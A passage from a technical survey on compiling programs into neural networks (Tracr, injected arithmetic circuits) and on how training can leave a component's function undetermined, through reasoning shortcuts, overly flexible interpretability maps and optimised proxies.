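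The exact version of each program was almost impossible to train. If the network chooses an option with probability $p$, training can change that choice at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.000001 when $p$ is 0.999999. Bunel and colleagues therefore started from a version in which the right choice was the most likely one but the others also had some probability. The loss rewarded correct answers and penalised every extra step.

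They ran the training 100 times for each task. The table shows the average number of steps taken by the original program and by the best one found, and how many runs found a correct program that was faster.

| Task | Pattern in the data | Original steps | Best steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one entry of an array | Always the same entry | 6 | 4 | 37% |
| Swap two entries | Always the same two | 10 | 6 | 27% |
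| Add 1 to every entry | Equal entries, fixed length | 40 | 16 | 84% |
| Find an item in a linked list | List stored in order | 18 | 11 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | None | 20 | 9 | 12% |
| Sort an array | Only the start is unsorted | 38 | 18 | 74% |

For the reading and swapping tasks, every successful run produced a network that could be translated back into exact code. The trained program for adding 1 could not be translated this way. It wrote to several memory cells at once, each with some probability, and produced its output with about 90% confidence. It was faster than any ordinary program that Bunel and colleagues could think of.

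After further training, a program may still be readable but no longer do its original job. If every request in the training data is for the same entry, the fastest program stores that entry's address as a constant and ignores the request, so it gives wrong answers to requests for any other entry. Bunel and colleagues counted this as success because they tested the programs on data with the same pattern, but a designer who wanted to keep the general function would not.

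### Compiling a program into a transformer

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformer weights. One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
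is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line processes each token separately, so the compiler turns it into an MLP that acts as a lookup table, writing 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. The other two lines combine information from several positions, so they become an attention head. `select` determines which positions the head attends to, here the current one and all earlier ones, and `aggregate` averages `is_x` over them.

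| Token | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP writes `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head averages | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Head writes `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head normally gives at least a little weight to every position it can see. To average over only the selected positions, Tracr scores them 1 and the others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100 before the head turns them into weights. At "b", the first three positions each get a weight of 1/3, and the last "x" gets about $e^{-100}$ times as much, which is effectively zero.

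The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, with a separate dimension for each possible token and position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each variable has its own dimension throughout the network, even if only one layer uses that variable. This makes the network easy to read but wastes dimensions.

Tracr also needs a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, and it omits the rescaling steps that real transformers use. RASP programs compute definite answers, whereas a language model adjusts the probabilities of many possible next tokens. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. They built Tracr mainly to give interpretability researchers networks whose workings are known. Gupta and colleagues' benchmark also provides such networks.

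### What compression did to the layout

Lindner and colleagues also squeezed the compiled networks into fewer dimensions to study superposition. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, which translates between the original stream and a narrower one. Every layer uses $W$ to write to the narrow stream and its transpose to read from it. The loss was

$$L=L_{\text{out}}+\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2$$

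where $L_{\text{out}}$ measures errors in the final answer, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ before and after compression. Training therefore penalised the compressed network for departing from the original at any layer.

The "x"-counting network needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to work about as well as before. In the 8-dimension version, the input for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, although the first two overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The inputs for the other letters disappeared, since the program doesn't need to distinguish "a" from "b". Superposition appeared among the position variables, where it does little harm because only one of them is active at each token.

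The results for a sorting program were less reassuring. The program works out where each number belongs in the sorted list, then moves it there. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for the target position. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each position, so it represented the fourth of five positions as (0,0,0,1,0). The compressed network seemed to store the position as a number in a single dimension.

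The variable still did its job, but its format had changed, even though the designers had frozen the program's own weights and penalised changes in every layer. An auditor who relied on the compiler's labels would have looked for it in the wrong format. Unlike compression, ordinary further training does not force the variables closer together.

### Getting a program back out

*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), reverses Tracr's approach by restricting a transformer so that whatever it learns can be converted into code. Each head and MLP reads particular variables and writes its result to its own place, and the choice of variables is settled by the end of training. The function stays readable during training, whereas further training may make a Tracr model's function unreadable. However, Tracr lets the designer choose the function, while here training determines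 it.

Other researchers have tried to recover programs from weights without such a restriction. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. For 73% of new networks, the decompiled program behaved the same as the original, and for 26% it was identical. However, the decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. They also tested it only on uncompressed Tracr models, whose weights are very different from those of trained models.

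Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small transformers trained in the ordinary way as very long RASP programs, then removed every part that made little difference to the predictions. This often produced a short program that a person could follow when the network could handle longer inputs than those in its training data, but it did not work for networks that failed on longer inputs. The same method could in principle show how further training has changed a compiled program, at least in a small model.

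### Compiled parts inside language models

A compiled program could give a language model an exact skill, such as arithmetic, while the rest of the model handles language. Weng and colleagues tried this in 2023 with compiled neural networks (CoNNs). Saldyt and Kambhampati write in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (2024) that in this design a compiled calculator writes the tokens of the answer itself, and that the design does not allow training for new tasks.

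Later papers disagree about how the system decides when to use the calculator. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) describes handwritten rules, while *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes adapters trained by gradient descent. If the system uses handwritten rules, the model hasn't learned to use the calculator, and its weights need not change, so its general ability should be unaffected.

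Saldyt and Kambhampati wanted a language model to learn when to use compiled algorithms. They attached an expanded version of Bunel and colleagues' computer to the end of LLaMA 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and filled it with a library of these algorithms. They froze the algorithms and trained all the model's own weights. The model had to choose the right algorithm and inputs for a sentence such as "Add 3 and 4", and the training supervised only the final answer.

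With a calculator for numbers below 128, the model learned to do this perfectly within nine passes through the training data. With a sorting algorithm, the system sorted only 37% of 8-letter strings and 33% of 12-letter ones, even though the library's algorithm was correct. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the difficulty of extracting single letters from tokens that often contain several. The algorithm also takes hundreds of steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them to reach the model. Freezing therefore preserved the function but did not ensure that the model gave it the right inputs. The experiments covered only algorithmic tasks, so they don't show how training all the weights affected the model's general ability.

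Vergara-Browne and Soto put the program into the model's existing weights. They used a Tracr model as a teacher for GPT-2-large, with separate runs for checking brackets, counting the letter "x", and adding numbers. The loss had three parts. One rewarded correct answers, and another kept the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to the original ones. The third trained the model so that a linear map could turn its residual stream into the teacher's, layer by layer.

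They also wanted the model to use this information, so after the last of these layers they kept the part of the stream that the map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding values from another example. The model could then get the answer right consistently only by using the part that held the program's variables. Gupta and colleagues' strict training uses swaps for much the same purpose.

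The model answered correctly 99.9% of the time on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, scoring at least 99.7% on each task. General ability hardly changed. Perplexity on Shakespeare's plays rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4, and accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word stayed within 0.1 points of 58.8%. Scores on two smaller classification tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

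In the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that held the answer hurt performance more than adding it to random directions, so the model seems to use the answer directions. But tests on unusual inputs show that it did not adopt the whole program. The table compares this model with the fine-tuned one on inputs that the compiled program handles perfectly.

| Unusual input | With the program as teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning |
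|---|---|---|
| Brackets with only the last one missing | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Sums with repeated carrying, such as 299 + 1 | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting when every letter is an "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting with "z" in place of "y" | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The program ignores every letter except "x", so changing "y" to "z" should make no difference. A model that fails this test is not running the program on these inputs, even if the program's variables can be read from its activations on familiar inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge this limit. They used one random seed and did not train the models further after the injection.

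### Circuits added without training

In November 2026, Sah calculated the weights of arithmetic circuits without gradient descent and added them to two finished language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. Each circuit gets its own new dimensions in the residual stream, 1,140 of them in Granite. Sah shows that fitting the circuits into the existing dimensions would always lose some information, because these models already use all of them.

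The main obstacle was the rescaling that Tracr leaves out. Before each layer, these models divide the whole stream by its typical size, which can vary more than 250-fold between tokens. A circuit that stores the number $x$ therefore finds $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is unknown. Sah's circuits store a reference value $r$ next to it and compute the ratio, so that the unknown factor cancels:

$$\frac{\lambda x}{\lambda r}=\frac{x}{r}$$

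With Sah's arithmetic circuits added, the Granite model scored 99.2% and the Qwen model 100% on 1,200 six-digit arithmetic problems. After LoRA fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead, the same models scored 42% and 62%. The circuits switch on when an arithmetic problem appears and return control to the language model after the answer, so the model does not have to learn to use them. The models with circuits passed all 14 preregistered checks for loss of language ability, and the circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests. Sah did not train these models after adding the circuits, so the results don't show how well the circuits would survive further training.

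### Whether an unprotected program would last

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote one set of BERT weights by hand to prove that BERT could solve a logical reasoning task, then separately trained an ordinary BERT on examples. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite the paper as evidence that compiled functions do not last under further training. They write that Zhang and colleagues compiled logical reasoning into BERT and found that gradient descent immediately moved away from it, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that experiment.

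The task was to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. In the handwritten version, the first layer parses the problem and each later layer performs one step of reasoning. This version solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. The trained BERT scored 95.5% on six-step problems generated the same way as its training data, but 57.3% on those generated by another method, although both methods could produce any problem of this kind.

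The trained network had learned to rely on statistical hints. For example, a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules, and in the training data it followed in 93% of the problems with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this hint from the data, the score rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

So training does not necessarily find the exact procedure, even when the network has room for it and the data are consistent with it. Whether a network that started with the procedure would keep it is a separate question. If a compiled network already gives confident, correct answers, its loss on that task is close to zero and causes little change to the weights. Training on other material is more likely to damage the procedure, because it can alter any weights that the compiled function shares with the rest of the network. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly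 at every step, which could gradually degrade a function that is seldom needed for the training data.

A small Tracr model would be enough for a first test. Researchers could continue training it on its own task, on a related one and on unrelated text, and regularly use interchange interventions to check whether each variable still has the effect the program specifies. Without such measurements, freezing is the only dependable way to keep a compiled function's weights intact, but even then the rest of the model can learn to bypass the function or give it the wrong inputs.

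## When training leaves a component's function undetermined

A compiler writes a component's function directly into the weights, but training can only rule out functions that raise the loss. That is why the named modules that judged sentences about images could give correct answers without performing the subtasks they were named after.

### Two modules that report the wrong bit

Suppose one module reads a bit $a$, another reads a bit $b$, and a fixed rule computes the XOR of their outputs, which is 1 when the outputs differ. The designer supervises only this final answer. If both modules output the opposite of what they read, the answer is still always right.

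| True bits | Reported bits | XOR, true | XOR, reported | AND, true | AND, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Supervising $a$ AND $b$ as well rules this out, because the flipped bits give the wrong AND whenever the two bits are equal.

An interchange intervention on the XOR answer would not detect the flip. Replacing the first module's output with its value for another bit $a'$ gives $(1-a')$ XOR $(1-b)$, which equals $a'$ XOR $b$, as the causal diagram predicts.

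Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. They studied systems in which a network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. If $g$ stands for the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ for the ones the network reports, and $\beta$ for the rule, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}-1$$

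The sum counts every mapping from true to reported concepts that always gives the right answer, and the −1 removes the correct mapping. An undivided network that reads both bits could map each of the four inputs to any of four pairs, which makes 256 possible mappings. Sixteen of them always give the right XOR, so 15 are shortcuts. With a separate module for each bit, the only shortcut is to flip both bits. Requiring the right AND as well rules out that shortcut, but it leaves the undivided network with three, because (0,1) and (1,0) have the same XOR and the same AND.

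Shortcuts are common in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on the XOR of three bits, using every combination of bits, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the data almost perfectly. All of these runs had learned a shortcut. When the systems had to process each bit separately, none learned one. This would be expected if a single shared module reads each of the three bits, since flipping all three changes their XOR.

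### What settles the function

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the loss and the architecture, each of which a designer can change.

Correct answers are enough to determine a component's function if each answer can come from only one combination of concepts. For example, the rule $2a+b$ gives a different number for each pair of bits, but $a$ OR $b$ gives 1 for three of the four pairs, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

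A second task can remove the ambiguity. In the 2023 experiments, the three systems learned from three pairs of handwritten digits. They scored 0 out of 100 at identifying the digits when trained on sums alone, between 38 and 78 when trained on products alone, and at least 98 when trained on both.

Architecture can also determine a module's function. If one module reads every digit separately and the data include pairs of equal digits, training on sums is enough. Two 4s add up to 8, so the module has to output 4 for each. XOR doesn't determine the function this way, because two equal bits always give 0. For rules that do, such as sums, the error in the concepts has a mathematical bound, but a loose one. With two digits, the bound shrinks only with the square root of the error in the answers, so an answer error of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only that the concept error is at most on the order of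 1 in 100.

The guarantee fails if the data leave out too much. Marconato and colleagues also trained systems on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The systems processed the digits separately and scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, but less than 1 on the digits. With so few pairs, a network can exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right.

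The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. An undivided network may need labels for every combination of concepts, since it can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Labels can also lower performance on the main task. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, they raised one system's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for choosing actions from 71.4 to 68.2. Without labels, such a system can confuse pedestrians with red lights, because a car must stop for both. The confusion becomes harmful if the concepts are reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency.

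A component's function can remain undetermined even when no swap of two concepts preserves the answers, because a longer cycle may preserve them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives such a case. As a simple illustration, suppose one module reads two digits from 0 to 2, and training supervises their difference modulo 3. Consistently mistaking any two digits for each other gives some wrong answers, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and 2 as 0 never does.

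*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no shortcuts of this all-or-nothing kind, a network with the lowest possible loss has the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the system cannot become more confident by splitting probability between concepts that imply different answers. It covers only inputs like those in the training data.

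The problem is harder when the network also learns the rule, as in most concept bottlenecks. A learned final layer can undo flipped bits, so training on the output of AND no longer rules them out. Bortolotti and colleagues accept such relabelling as long as the final layer reverses it in every case. But a designer who needs a unit named "$a$" to mean $a$ would have to supply some concept labels.

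Other failures are more serious. In one example, the task is to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can learn to output 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answer on all the training data but gives −1 for the missing combination.

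### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

Researchers who study trained networks often have to search for a change of coordinates, or map, that shows where a variable is stored. If the map is too flexible, it can perform the computation they are trying to find in the network.

The earlier network A shows how this can happen. Its three units hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and it outputs the second unit, so the first and third don't affect the output. Suppose a researcher defines a new coordinate as the second unit minus the third, which equals $x+y$, and keeps the first and third units as the other coordinates. On the input (1,2,3), replacing the new coordinate with its value from (4,5,6) sets it to 9. Converting back to units adds the third unit, 3, and puts 12 in the second. The network then outputs 12, as the diagram predicts, even though the conversion rather than the network did the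 addition.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the map can be as complicated as necessary, it can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output
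- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers
- the network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can store the algorithm's answer after each swap, along with activations that make the network output that answer.

The problem also appeared in experiments outside the theorem's assumptions. The researchers tested Pythia language models on choosing a sentence's indirect object. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which represented the order of the names. A flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly even to models with random weights, which could not do the task. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. The success of linear maps followed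 the model's performance more closely.

A perfect match may reflect overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names absent from its training data, it matched poorly. They conclude that researchers should test whether a map works on new inputs. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although there are clear examples in small networks. This makes linear maps a reasonable first choice but doesn't prove that they are sufficient. Linear maps can also be too permissive, since the map for network A is linear.

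A designer who chooses the component and a simple map before training largely avoids the search, because training then has to fit the network to that map. With $x+y$ assigned to the first unit and no change of coordinates, network A outputs 6 instead of 12 and fails immediately. Some ambiguity remains. Unassigned parts can still affect the answer unless the designer uses strict interchange training, and flipped bits would still pass.

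### Optimising a measure of interpretability

Designers may also train for a property that usually accompanies a clear division of labour, such as easily described neurons or few connections between clusters. Training can then improve that property without producing the division of labour.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to understand with softmax linear units, the early form of activation sparsity mentioned above. Each unit turns its activation $x_i$ into

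$$x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

so that strong activations suppress weak ones. A list of activations (4,0,0,0) becomes about (3.8,0,0,0), while a mixture (1,1,0,0) shrinks to about (0.37,0.37,0,0). In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a plausible explanation rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

The models performed worse, however, until the researchers added a rescaling step. If this step divides each list by its root-mean-square size, the two lists become (2,0,0,0) and (1.4,1.4,0,0). Rescaling therefore raises the strength of the mixture, the second list, from about a tenth of the first list's to 70%. Some features seem to have become clearer while others moved into weak mixtures, where they were harder to find.

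Adding a measure of interpretability to the loss creates a similar risk to this change of architecture, because training can improve the measure by any available means. For example, when Filan and colleagues penalised connections between clusters, training improved some networks' scores by disconnecting a few neurons.

In the experiment with 16 digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged the systems to report all ten digits equally often. In one system, the score on sums rose from 85.1 to 98.1 while the score on digits stayed at 0.1. A network that has swapped the digits' meanings can still satisfy the penalty, because it can report all ten equally often. In another system, the penalty raised the digit score from 0.3 to 53.9 but lowered the score on sums from 98.1 to 81.9.

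Even accurate concepts can be poor in other ways. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) evaluated bottlenecks trained on concept labels or scores from vision-language models. They measured accuracy separately from concept leakage and from how far the concepts were mixed together. Accuracy and quality were not strongly correlated, so training for accurate concepts may not improve the other measures.

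### Testing whether two networks work the same way

A designer who knows a small network's mechanism may want to check whether a larger or further-trained network still works the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for this that does not require a description of the mechanism.

Researchers can test whether two networks share a mechanism by making variants of each network, changing parts that don't affect the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share a mechanism, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, the score is 0.

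To check the test, they wrote six programs that determine whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and used Gupta and colleagues' training method to produce 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Pairs of networks based on the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

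On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

The test compares whole mechanisms without checking what each component does. Because it allows linear conversion, it would probably treat a network with flipped bits as equivalent to one with the right bits.

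### Excluding each failure

Designers can check for reasoning shortcuts before training if they know the rule and which combinations of concepts the data contain. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview describes a program called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts, assuming that the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives a procedure for checking whether any exist. If they do, designers can add a task, more varied data, separate modules or concept labels. Even one labelled example per concept may be enough if examples of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's activations.

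A designer without concept labels can train several networks and compare their concept outputs. If the networks all give the right answers but differ on a concept, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

A flexible map can create a match by itself, so the designer should fix the component and the map in advance. If the designer has to search for them, running the same search on a random network shows how much of the match the map alone can produce. The designer should also test the map on kinds of input not used to fit it, such as new names.

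A designer who relies on proxies needs at least one test that is neither part of the loss nor used to choose between training runs. Predicting the network's mistakes on unusual inputs is a good option, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit, because a network that only looks well organised is unlikely to make the predicted mistakes.
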